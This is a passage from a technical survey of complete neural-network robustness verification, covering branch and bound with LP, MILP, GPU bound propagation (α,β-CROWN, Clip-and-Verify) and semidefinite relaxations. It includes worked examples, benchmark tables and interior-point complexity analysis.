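*Fast and Complete* presents a complete branch-and-bound verifier that uses α-CROWN in place of LPs. On three networks, the verifier was about 10, 4 and 20 times faster than the best LP-based verifier. These 2020 speedups reflect both an algorithm that needs less computation and the use of a GPU.

LP solvers are still useful, however. *Fit-LRP* (2026) uses exact linear programming on CPUs to find the best final linear bound for control systems, and reports that it can beat the leading GPU-based branch-and-bound tools on the hardest instances. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies images in which only a few pixels may change, uses Gurobi to solve some subproblems as MILPs. On the smallest network in the study, replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN, a leading GPU verifier, made the runs 10 times slower on average. A small problem leaves a GPU with little to do in parallel.

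### How large a network bound propagation can handle

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) reports using bound propagation on a GPU to verify a 34-layer image classifier with almost a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds. The method gains much of its speed from the sparse weights of convolutional layers and from stopping early once a neuron's bounds are good enough. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* puts the current scale at millions of neurons.

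A bound computed for such a network may still be too loose to prove anything. The large networks in the 2020 experiments had all undergone some form of robust or adversarial training. The affine-image paper notes that linear methods usually become less effective as the input region grows, even with branch and bound and extra inequalities, because more neurons become unstable and the relaxations become looser.

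The paper also identifies where α-CROWN loses tightness. If the pre-activations of one layer could take any values within their separate intervals, the best slopes would give the exact minimum over the box formed by those intervals. The loss arises because the real pre-activations fill only part of the box, while α-CROWN's linear bounds must hold over all of it. For example, if the pre-activations form a ball in a layer with 10,000 neurons, the corners of the box are 100 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

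## Branch and bound for the two exact forms

Branch and bound is the standard way to solve both exact forms, the MILP and the QCQP, and it is the splitting search inside most complete verifiers. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that earlier verification methods for ReLU networks are special cases of branch and bound.

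### Three unstable neurons and five LPs

Take the two-neuron layer from before with ε = 1, and feed its outputs into a third neuron:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1), \quad f = 1.5 - z_3.$$

The true maximum of $z_1 + z_2$ is 2, so $z_3$ is at most 1, the smallest margin is 0.5, and the network is robust. But the triangle LP allows $z_1 + z_2 = 3$, so its bounds on the third pre-activation are −1 and 2, and all three neurons count as unstable.

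The verifier starts with all three triangle relaxations, which allow $z_3$ to reach 2 and give a bound of −0.5 on f. It then splits neuron 1. The inactive case adds the constraints $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and $z_1 = 0$, and the active case adds $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so non-negative bounds on f in both would prove robustness.

| Subproblem | Bound on f | Next step |
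|---|---|---|
| All neurons relaxed | −0.5 | Split neuron 1 |
| 1 inactive | 0.17 | Discard |
| 1 active | −0.5 | Split neuron 2 |
| 1 active, 2 inactive | 0.17 | Discard |
| 1 active, 2 active | 0.17 | Discard |

When neuron 1 is inactive, the third pre-activation is at most 1, so the triangle of neuron 3 limits $z_3$ to 4/3. When neuron 1 is active, the relaxation still allows $z_1 + z_2 = 3$ at x = (1, 1), so the verifier has to split neuron 2 as well. Both new cases limit $z_1 + z_2$ to 2, which completes the proof.

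Three neurons have eight combinations of states, but the search needed only five LPs, and neuron 3 stayed relaxed throughout. The search can end sooner if the network is not robust. After each LP, the verifier can run the network on the input from the LP's solution, and if the margin is negative, that input is a counterexample.

A MILP solver builds the same tree, because fixing a binary variable is equivalent to splitting the ReLU, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) proves. The solver branches on a variable that is fractional in the LP's solution, according to *Speeding Up MIP Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026). One optimal corner of the first LP is x = (1, −1), where the three binary variables are 1/2, 1 and 1. If the LP returns this corner, the solver can split only neuron 1.

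### What to split

A poor choice of neuron makes the tree larger. If the verifier splits neuron 3 first, it settles the inactive case at once, but the active case keeps the bound of −0.5 and still needs both of the other splits. The verifier then solves seven LPs in total. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that the scalability of verification depends critically on this choice.

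Strong branching, the most thorough rule, solves both new LPs for every candidate before choosing one. It usually produces much smaller trees than other rules, but with K candidates each decision requires solving 2K LPs. Many verifiers instead rank the neurons by a score from one backward pass. The branching order can affect solving time even when the model stays the same. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran the solver Gurobi on a MILP with 45 binary variables, using two fixed branching orders. It reached the same bound in 251 seconds with one and 448 seconds with the other.

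A verifier can also split the input region. In the example, halving the range of $x_2$ lowers the LP bound on $z_1 + z_2$ from 3 to 2.67, and halving it again lowers the bound to 2.4, while two levels of neuron splits reach the exact value of 2. Input splitting does even worse with hundreds of inputs, since halving every coordinate of a 784-pixel image once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore splits only ReLUs. Input splitting remains common for control systems, which often have only a few inputs.

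### Unstable neurons drive the cost

The tree can reach 2ᵏ leaves for k unstable neurons, as in the enumeration of on/off states, or about 10¹⁸ for k = 60. At a thousand leaves per second, a full tree takes 17 minutes for k = 20 and 36 million years for k = 60. Stable neurons make each LP somewhat larger but add no branches, so the total number of neurons, n, mainly affects the time per node.

Tighter pre-activation bounds can reduce k. If neuron 3 in the example had a bias of −2.5, the LP upper bound on its pre-activation would be 0.5, but the true maximum would be −0.5. Exact bounds would show that the neuron is always inactive, so the verifier would not need a binary variable for it.

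Tighter bounds also improve the constants l and u for neurons that remain unstable. With the original bias of −1, the exact upper limit on the third pre-activation is 1 instead of 2. Using that limit in the first LP gives $z_3 \le 1$ and f ≥ 0.5, so the verifier doesn't need to branch.

### MILP verification in 2017

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built their verifier around these two effects. It bounds each neuron by interval arithmetic, then solves LPs only for neurons that still look unstable, stopping as soon as one bound settles the neuron's state. It also eliminates rival classes whose logits can't be the highest anywhere in the input region before solving the MILP. On small digit classifiers, it found the smallest adversarial perturbation 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, the leading exact verifier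 at the time.

Tjeng and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time on a convolutional digit classifier with about 121 unstable neurons. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image, almost all of it spent computing the pre-activation bounds. The MILP solver explored 1.91 nodes on average and none on the median image, far below the worst case of roughly 2¹²¹.

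Replacing both −l and u with the larger of the two raised the average to 1,279 nodes and the time to 4,598 seconds. This change loosens the relaxation in the same way as the single constant M described earlier. In another test, computing the bounds over the whole input space instead of the small box around the image raised the average to 650 nodes.

The next table shows that the total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of running time. All five networks classify digits, and every run used ε = 0.1 and a time limit of 1,200 seconds.

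| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Rivals eliminated (mean) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, robust (LP dual) | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, robust (LP dual) | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, robust (SDP dual) | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

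The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one takes 39 times as long to verify. The network with 500 ReLUs takes longer than the one with 48,064. These last two networks have about the same number of unstable neurons, but the verifier could not eliminate any rival class on the smaller one.

The largest network in the study classified small colour photographs and had 107,496 units, several orders of magnitude more than any network a complete verifier had handled before. The verifier took 15 seconds per image on average and reached its time limit on only 0.31% of images. However, the network was trained with a robust training method that makes verification easier, and it misclassified 73% of the test images even without perturbation. Salman and colleagues' results are a better guide to ordinary training, where their MILP solver left up to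 28% of images undecided on a network with only 200 hidden neurons.

### Bound propagation at every node

Newer verifiers keep the tree but replace the LP at each node with a backward pass on a GPU. They then need a way to use the split constraints. Suppose a neuron with pre-activation $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is active in some subproblem, and the backward pass ends with the linear function $2x_1 + x_2$. Over the box from −1 to 1 in each input, its minimum is −3. But the active case only includes inputs with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, so for any β ≥ 0,

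$$2x_1 + x_2 \;\ge\; 2x_1 + x_2 - \beta(x_1 + x_2 - 1) \;\ge\; \beta - |2 - \beta| - |1 - \beta|.$$

At β = 2 the bound is 1, which is exact. β-CROWN gives every split such a multiplier and uses gradient ascent to improve both these multipliers and the slopes of α-CROWN. The combined tool is α,β-CROWN.

In practice, β-CROWN uses the multipliers only for the final margin. It computes the pre-activation bounds once, at the root of the tree, and keeps them in every subproblem, because updating them at every node would take too long. The five-LP example also kept its root bounds. If the verifier had recomputed the upper limit of neuron 3 in each case, the three discarded cases would have had bounds of 0.5 instead of 0.17.

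*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduces two faster ways to tighten these bounds inside the tree. The first, complete clipping, solves the problem exactly for one β. The bound is a concave, piecewise-linear function of β, with kinks at β = 1 and β = 2 in the example, so sorting the kinks is enough to find the maximum. With several split constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, even when limited to 10 simplex iterations, took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy.

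Relaxed clipping takes less work because it only shrinks the input box. In the example, $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ and the upper limits of 1 imply that neither input is negative. Over the smaller box, $2x_1 + x_2$ is at least 0, which is weaker than the exact bound of 1, but all the neurons can use the same box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, updating the bounds this way takes about 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a new pass through the network.

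The table shows how many properties each method verified on four competition benchmarks of image classifiers, and the average time per verified property. The second column gives the maximum number that any method could verify. BICCOS, the method from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turns proved subproblems into inequalities that exclude the same combinations of states elsewhere in the tree.

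| Benchmark | Upper limit | β-CROWN | Clip-and-Verify with β-CROWN | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 29 | 20 (29 s) | 22 (28 s) | 27 (46 s) |
| cifar10-resnet | 72 | 60 (9 s) | 63 (6 s) | 64 (12 s) |
| cifar100-2024 | 168 | 119 (8 s) | 126 (7 s) | 131 (8 s) |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 157 | 135 (9 s) | 140 (9 s) | 144 (10 s) |

Clip-and-Verify is part of the version of α,β-CROWN that won the 2025 competition. Its largest branch-and-bound trees come from problems in controlling flying robots. On one of these problems, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days without clipping, but finished in 22 hours with complete clipping, after 1.1 billion subproblems.

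### Partial MILP

More computing time helps little on hard networks. Each extra level can double the size of the tree, so 200 times as much time may add fewer than eight levels. Liao and colleagues measured this on networks whose training had not made them easy to verify, using the first 100 images for each network. The table shows the share of images for which a verifier found neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample, and the average time per image. It also includes ResNet, an easy network trained to be verifiable, for comparison.

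| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 57% (7 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 56% (7 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Digits, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 53% (6 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 28% (4 s) | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |
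| Photographs, ResNet | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) |

Hybrid MILP, their own method, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds. For the images that remain, it computes pre-activation bounds layer by layer with many small MILPs. Each one gives binary variables to only K neurons and keeps the triangle for the rest. The worst case is therefore about

$$N \cdot 2^K \cdot (\text{time for one LP})$$

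for N neurons, instead of a tree over all the unstable neurons at once. On the fully connected networks, K is about 48 for the second hidden layer, 21 for the third, and smaller still for deeper layers. Of course 2⁴⁸ is still an enormous number, and the method depends on Gurobi discarding most of the tree.

The five-LP example shows why this can work. A small MILP with binary variables for neurons 1 and 2 proves that the third pre-activation is at most 1. With that bound, the final LP gives f ≥ 0.5 without a binary variable for neuron 3.

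The difficulty is choosing the K neurons. Liao and colleagues solve one LP for the target neuron and measure how far each relaxed output is from the true ReLU output at that solution. For a neuron in the previous layer, the score is this difference multiplied by the neuron's weight. A longer formula covers the layer before that. They prove that making a single neuron exact never improves the bound by more than its score, so if the score is zero, making only that neuron exact cannot help. In one test, 4 binary variables chosen this way gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by an older rule based on weights and interval widths.

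On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, a full MILP verified only 40% of the images and took an average of 6,100 seconds, with a limit of 10,000, while Hybrid MILP verified 77% in 46 seconds. But an older variant of β-CROWN, which uses full MILPs to refine the pre-activation bounds, also left only 13% undecided on this network and took 92 seconds. The advantage of Hybrid MILP is clearer on larger networks, where that variant could not run.

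Clip-and-Verify seems to have narrowed the remaining gap. On CNN-B-Adv with BICCOS, it verified 51.5% of the images out of a possible 65%, leaving 13.5% undecided. Hybrid MILP left 11% undecided on a different and slightly harder set of images. The running times are hard to compare because those for Clip-and-Verify are averages over verified images only, while the 417 seconds for Hybrid MILP is an average over all images.

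### Branching on the QCQP

A general QCQP solver works with products instead of on/off states. It replaces each product xy by a new variable w and limits w by the McCormick inequalities. If x lies between $x_l$ and $x_u$, and y between $y_l$ and $y_u$, they are

$$w \ge x_l\,y + y_l\,x - x_l y_l, \qquad w \ge x_u\,y + y_u\,x - x_u y_u,$$

$$w \le x_u\,y + y_l\,x - x_u y_l, \qquad w \le x_l\,y + y_u\,x - x_l y_u.$$

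Each inequality follows from multiplying two differences whose signs are known. For example, $(x - x_l)(y - y_l) \ge 0$ gives the first. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two range widths. To reduce it, the solver splits the range of x or y and writes new inequalities for each part, which is why the method is called spatial branching.

For a ReLU, the quality of the relaxation depends on how the solver writes the product. Let s = z − y, which lies between 0 and −l. The ReLU equation is then zs = 0, and the second McCormick inequality becomes

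$$u\,s - l\,z + u\,l \le 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad z \le \frac{u\,(y - l)}{u - l}.$$

This is the upper line of the triangle, so the first bound is no better than the MILP's. The relaxation is looser if the solver expands the equation to z² − zy = 0 and bounds the two products separately. For l = −1 and u = 1, it then allows outputs up to 2/3 at y = 0, while the triangle allows outputs up to 1/2.

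The splits are also usually worse. Splitting y at zero is the same as splitting the ReLU, but a general solver may split elsewhere. If y ranges from −1 to 3 and the solver splits at the midpoint, the upper part is stable, but the lower part still runs from −1 to 1 and contains the kink. A tree of ReLU splits has at most k levels and ends with an exact answer. Spatial branching has no such limit, and in general it stops when the error falls below a chosen tolerance. A solver could avoid this problem by recognising that zs = 0 means z = 0 or s = 0, but it would then be branching in the same way as a MILP solver.

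This comparison is based on the form of the relaxations, and there is little evidence from actual runs. Timed tests of general solvers such as Gurobi, SCIP and BARON on the QCQP form of the same networks would be needed to show how much slower they are. Spatial branching is more useful when the problem contains products that binary variables cannot replace, such as those between uncertain weights and neuron values.

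### Fewer nodes or faster nodes

A tighter bound usually reduces the number of subproblems but increases the time spent on each, so the total time can fall or rise. Zhou and colleagues observed both results on two benchmarks with input splitting. On lsnc, a set of control problems, complete clipping needed 5.3 million subproblems and relaxed clipping needed 66 million. But each subproblem took about 11 times as long with complete clipping, so the total time fell by only 14%. On nn4sys, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 7% but took 2.4 times as long overall.

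A semidefinite bound is an extreme case of the same trade-off. In the three-neuron example, the SDP bound on $z_1 + z_2$ is 1 + √2, so $z_3$ is at most 1.41 and f is at least 0.09. One SDP settles the query without branching, while the triangle relaxation needs five LPs. The five LPs are still faster here, but SDPs can be faster when the tree is deep. A bound that closes every branch d levels earlier makes the tree about 2ᵈ times smaller, so an SDP that takes 1,000 times as long as an LP makes up the extra time if it saves ten levels.

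The SDP has to save more levels of branching to compete with bound propagation on a GPU. In the 22-hour run described above, Clip-and-Verify processed about 14,000 subproblems per second. If an SDP takes a minute, the GPU can process about 850,000 subproblems in that time, so the SDP would have to save about 20 levels. The number depends on the network. The GPU would be slower on a large image classifier, but the SDP would also take longer. An interior-point solver can also reuse little of the solution from the parent node.

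Semidefinite bounds can settle cases that a MILP solver does not settle in time. For the one-layer network with 500 ReLUs in Tjeng and colleagues' study, an earlier semidefinite verifier by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang certified 372 test images on which the MILP solver timed out. Counting these certificates would lower the upper bound on the network's robust error from 30.8% to about 27.1%. However, the network was trained to minimise a semidefinite bound, so the comparison favours the semidefinite verifier.

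### Branching on semidefinite relaxations

*Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) splits the input region and solves an LP or SDP on each part. (This is a different Anderson from the one behind the single-neuron inequalities.) The paper proves that splitting tightens both relaxations and that a suitable finite partition removes the LP's error completely. Finding the two-part partition with the smallest actual LP error is NP-hard, so the paper instead minimises a worst-case estimate of the error, a problem with a simple closed-form solution. The resulting cut is generally not parallel to an input axis.

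The averaging picture of the SDP explains why splitting the inputs works. In the two-neuron example, the relaxation was loose because $x_2$ could have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. For an input between l and u with mean μ, the quadratic input constraint limits the variance to

$$(\mu - l)(u - \mu) \;\le\; \frac{(u - l)^2}{4}.$$

Splitting the range from −1 to 1 at zero lowers this limit from 1 to 1/4, and splitting it into p equal parts lowers it to 1/p². Anderson and colleagues use a related geometric measure of how far the SDP solution is from rank one, and show that equal parts are best when all the cuts are along one direction. With d inputs, however, a full grid has pᵈ parts and needs an SDP for each.

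The experiments included classifiers for the Iris dataset, which has only four measurements per flower. Partitioning proved robustness in cases where the undivided relaxation could not. This supports the theory but provides little evidence about networks with hundreds of inputs. A 2025 journal version, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness*, presents the same approach as a form of branch and bound.

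In 2023, Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, started from the part of the QCQP that makes it nonconvex. They show that the matrix in each ReLU equation has at most one negative eigenvalue. Let v be the corresponding eigenvector and t the product of v with the neuron values. In the exact problem, the matrix variable contains a quantity q that equals t², while the SDP requires only q ≥ t². Lan and colleagues also limit q from above by the straight line through the ends of the parabola,

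$$q \;\le\; (l_t + u_t)\,t - l_t u_t,$$

where $l_t$ and $u_t$ are the limits on t. This adds at most one linear constraint per ReLU, and they prove that the resulting bound is at least as tight as that of the best earlier SDP. The distance between the line and the parabola is at most $(u_t - l_t)^2/4$. For t between −1 and 2, that is 2.25, and halving the range would reduce it to 0.56.

Lan and colleagues combine this relaxation with branch and bound and prove that the method can close the gap to the exact answer. They report that it verified more images than the earlier methods in their comparison, with an acceptable increase in running time. The proof gives no upper bound on the number of SDPs the search may need to solve.

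*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* adds constraints to the SDP instead of branching. It searches for each new constraint by solving a smaller optimization problem, and a negative optimum guarantees that the constraint will reduce the gap. This replaces an exponentially growing set of subproblems with a sequence of SDPs, but each is as large as the original.

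## Why interior-point methods for semidefinite relaxations run out of time and memory

A semidefinite bound takes extra time and memory to compute because of the linear system that an interior-point method solves at each iteration. The size of that system depends on the number of constraints, m, which differs enormously between relaxations that are all called "SDP".

### The linear system behind one Newton step

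Take an SDP in standard form, with an N × N matrix X and constraints $\mathrm{Tr}(A_iX) = b_i$. At the current point, the solver approximates $t\,\mathrm{Tr}(CX) - \log\det X$ by a quadratic function and looks for the step Δ that minimises it and keeps the constraints satisfied. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$X^{-1}\Delta X^{-1} = X^{-1} - tC + \sum_{j=1}^m y_j A_j,$$

where the unknown $y_j$ are prices on the constraints. Multiplying by X on both sides expresses Δ in terms of these prices, and the requirement $\mathrm{Tr}(A_i\Delta) = 0$ then leaves

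$$\sum_{j=1}^m \mathrm{Tr}(A_i X A_j X)\, y_j = t\,\mathrm{Tr}(A_i X C X) - b_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

This is a system of m equations in m unknowns. An inequality constraint also gets one row, and its squared slack is added to the diagonal. Solvers such as MOSEK and SeDuMi improve the primal and dual solutions together. They replace X with a scaling matrix W built from both solutions, but the system has the same form.

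The linear system that an interior-point method solves at each iteration is dense even if the constraints are very sparse. Suppose constraint i limits only the diagonal entry of neuron p, and constraint j only that of neuron q. The constraints share no variable, but their entry in the system is $X_{pq}^2$, and a matrix in the interior of the feasible set usually has no zeros. In an LP, X would be diagonal and this entry would be zero. An LP solver can therefore work through a network one layer at a time, while a standard SDP solver has to treat all the constraints together. Zhang and Lavaei (2017) note in *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* that interior-point methods take about as long on a very sparse SDP with a rank-one solution as on a dense, full-rank SDP of the same size.

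Computing $XA_jX$ for every constraint takes on the order of $mN^3$ operations, combining the results in pairs takes $m^2N^2$, and factoring the system takes $m^3$. One iteration therefore costs about

$$mN^3 + m^2N^2 + m^3$$

operations. It needs memory for $m^2 + N^2$ numbers, most of it for the system if m is much larger than N.

### A few constraints per neuron

The basic SDP relaxation has N = n + 1 and at most about 4n constraints, so the two terms for forming the system grow like n⁴ and the factorisation term grows like n³. For the digit classifier with 984 neurons and 1,485 constraints, the formula gives 3.6 trillion operations to form the system and about 3.3 billion to factor it. The system takes only 18 megabytes to store.

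A solver can form the system faster by using the structure of the constraints. Each one is a product of two linear functions of the neuron values, such as z(z − y) = 0 or (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, so its matrix has the form $A_i = \tfrac12(a_ib_i^\top + b_ia_i^\top)$. Then

$$\mathrm{Tr}(A_iXA_jX) = \tfrac12\left[(a_i^\top X a_j)(b_i^\top X b_j) + (a_i^\top X b_j)(b_i^\top X a_j)\right].$$

All the numbers in brackets come from a few products of matrices whose dimensions are proportional to n. Each entry of the system then takes a handful of operations, and the whole iteration takes about n³. Not every solver exploits this structure, so in practice an iteration takes between n³ and n⁴ operations.

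Raghunathan and colleagues solved SDPs of this kind with MOSEK on a four-core CPU. Two of their networks each had 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, which gives n = 1,284 and 2,285 constraints. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. On average, the SDP took about 25 minutes per image and the LP about 5 minutes. An LP of this size should take seconds, even with nine rival classes, so YALMIP, the modelling toolbox that translated the problems for MOSEK, probably accounts for part of both times.

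### Constraints on every pair of neurons

Some tighter relaxations add a constraint for every pair of neurons, such as requiring each matrix entry to be nonnegative. With m = n(n + 1)/2 constraints, forming and factoring the system each take on the order of n⁶ operations, and storing it requires memory for on the order of n⁴ numbers.

The table compares the two cases at 8 bytes per entry on a computer that does 100 billion operations per second. The times are for one factorisation, using the more precise count of m³/3 operations. A solver usually needs 10 to 50 factorisations.

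| n | Memory, 4n constraints | Time, 4n constraints | Memory, all pairs | Time, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 MB | 0.2 ms | 0.2 GB | 0.4 s |
| 500 | 32 MB | 0.03 s | 125 GB | 1.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 128 MB | 0.2 s | 2 TB | 4.8 days |
| 10,000 | 12.8 GB | 3.6 minutes | 20,000 TB | 13,000 years |

Storing only half of the symmetric matrix would halve the memory. A verifier could also start without the pair constraints and add only those that the current solution violates, which keeps m small if few are needed.

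Jiang, Kathuria and colleagues (2020) report in *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* that m lies between N and N² in most SDP applications they know of. For the standard logarithmic barrier with the 1992 analysis, they list total running times of $N^{4.5}$ at m = N and $N^{6.5}$ at m = N². These are the n⁴ and n⁶ derived above, multiplied by the √N iterations the theory requires.

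A different barrier needs fewer iterations when m is smaller than N, but it doesn't reduce the total running time. Jiang and colleagues estimate that its more complicated derivatives make each iteration slower by a factor of m², which raises the two running times to $N^{6.5}$ and $N^{10.75}$.

### What the published exponents mean

Published complexity figures for semidefinite verifiers seem to contradict each other. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* states that interior-point methods take O(n⁶) time and O(n⁴) memory, where n is the number of neurons. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, give O(n³) per iteration, where n is the order of the matrix, which is proportional to the number of neurons. *SDP-CROWN* also describes the cost of semidefinite verifiers as cubic.

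The sixth-power running time is correct for an SDP with about n² constraints. But the 2020 paper applies the quartic memory figure to the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, which has only a few constraints per neuron. The memory figure is correct for that relaxation only if the solver receives the problem in an inefficient form.

The inefficient form makes every distinct entry of P a free variable and requires the resulting matrix to be positive semidefinite. This has the form of the dual of a standard SDP, so the solver's linear system has one row per free variable. With 1,284 neurons, there are 826,255 variables, and a dense system would take 5.5 terabytes of memory. Raghunathan and colleagues solved their SDPs on an ordinary four-core machine, so MOSEK cannot have stored such a system.

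The 2020 paper's claim that interior-point solvers cannot handle large convolutional networks still holds. At n = 50,000, even 4n constraints produce a dense linear system that takes 320 gigabytes to store.

The cubic figure is correct for operations on the matrix X alone, such as factoring it, and for a whole iteration if m is proportional to n and the solver uses the product structure of the constraints. It is too low for the relaxation that Zhang and colleagues study, because that relaxation requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. It also splits each neuron into two non-negative parts, so a network with 143 neurons needs a matrix of order at least 287. That gives more than 41,000 non-negativity constraints and a dense system with a calculated size of about 14 gigabytes, which explains why their interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network of this size.

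### Solving the system without storing it

An interior-point method can avoid storing the system matrix by using conjugate gradients, which solves linear equations using only products of that matrix with vectors. To compute each product, the solver adds up the matrices $y_jA_j$, multiplies the sum by W on both sides, and takes the trace of the result times each $A_i$. This requires storing about N² + m numbers instead of N² + m².

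Conjugate gradients converge slowly on an ill-conditioned system, one whose largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. As the solver approaches the optimum, some eigenvalues of W become much larger than the rest. Zhang and Lavaei show that the ratio of the system's largest eigenvalue to its smallest grows like 1/μ², where μ is the duality gap divided by N. Reducing the gap by a factor of 1,000 can therefore make this ratio a million times larger.

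They also show that the number of very large eigenvalues of W equals the rank k of the optimal matrix. Their solver computes the corresponding eigenvectors explicitly and corrects for them, so conjugate gradients need only a few tens of steps. Solving the whole SDP takes time proportional to N³k³ and memory proportional to N²k². In their tests, which included matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix), the method was up to N³ times faster than the standard one when m was of order N².

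*Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming* (Chiu and Zhang, 2024) rewrites the system so that it stays well conditioned in every iteration. In theory, this gives N³ time per iteration and N² memory, even at very high accuracy. A correction that speeds up convergence in practice raises these figures to N³r³ and N²r², where r is an upper bound on the rank of the solution.

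An interior-point iteration can take O(N³) time even with a constraint on every pair, but only if the optimal matrix has low rank. A verification SDP has a rank-one solution when the relaxation is exact, but the rank may be much higher when it is loose. Even a rank of 10 multiplies N³ by 1,000. Zhang and Lavaei's analysis also assumes strict feasibility, which relaxations of deep networks can lack.

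### The second-order moment relaxation

The basic SDP uses products of two neuron values. It is the first level of a sequence called moment relaxations, and the second level uses products of up to four. Its vector v contains 1, every neuron value, and every product of two neuron values. For n = 50, that is 1 + 50 + 1,275 = 1,326 entries, so the matrix $vv^\top$ has order 1,326. In general, the order at level d is

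$$\binom{n+d}{d},$$

or roughly $n^d$ for fixed d. Majumdar and colleagues give the same size for sum-of-squares constraints, which are the dual form of these relaxations, and name it as the reason why such SDPs quickly run into scalability limits.

Several positions in the matrix can contain the same product. For example, $x_1x_2 \cdot x_3x_4$ equals $x_1x_3 \cdot x_2x_4$. At n = 50, the upper half of the matrix, including the diagonal, has 879,801 positions but only

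$$\binom{54}{4} = 316{,}251$$

distinct moments, i.e. averages of products of up to four neuron values. If each moment is an unknown, the dense linear system fills 800 gigabytes, and one factorisation takes about 29 hours at the speed assumed above. The number of moments grows like n⁴/24, so memory grows like n⁸ and time like n¹². Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the memory by roughly 250.

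The ReLU equations remove some unknowns by replacing z² with zy. But 251,176 of the 316,251 products at n = 50 contain no square, and a system for those alone would still fill about 500 gigabytes. These figures are for the dense relaxation, which does not exploit the layers of the network.

### Deep networks lose strict feasibility

Without strict feasibility, the barrier −log det X is infinite on the whole feasible set, so there is no central path to follow. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that the basic relaxation loses strict feasibility as networks get deeper, and proposes that this loss, rather than running time or memory use, may have held back semidefinite verification.

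The test for strict feasibility is itself an SDP, which maximizes the smallest eigenvalue over all feasible matrices. If the maximum is positive, the relaxation is strictly feasible.

The study ran this test on networks with 20 neurons per layer and between 2 and 16 layers. It used ten images from each of two datasets, MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels because high-precision arithmetic is slow. With five networks for each combination of depth and dataset, there were 50 problems per combination. The study computed the bounds with α-CROWN and removed every neuron they showed to be inactive. The solver, SDPA-GMP, used 512-bit precision, or about 154 decimal digits.

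| Layers | MNIST: solved | MNIST: average smallest eigenvalue | Fashion-MNIST: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
| 6 | 98% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 98% |
| 8 | 98% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 94% |
| 10 | 18% | −4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26% |
| 12 | 2% | −8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4% |
| 16 | 0% | – | 0% |

The true optimum of the test can't be negative, because running the network on any allowed input gives a feasible positive semidefinite matrix. The negative averages are therefore numerical errors, and on their own they don't show whether the interior is empty or too thin to detect. However, the same solver found averages as small as 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ when the study removed the ReLU equations from the relaxation, so limited precision is less likely to explain the failures.

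#### Why the interior shrinks

The study identifies inactive neurons as one cause, since a quadratic bound with an upper limit of zero forces the neuron's diagonal entry to zero. According to the study, no fast method can find every inactive neuron. But a neuron that α-CROWN fails to recognise as inactive has a positive upper bound in the SDP, so this constraint doesn't force its entry to zero.

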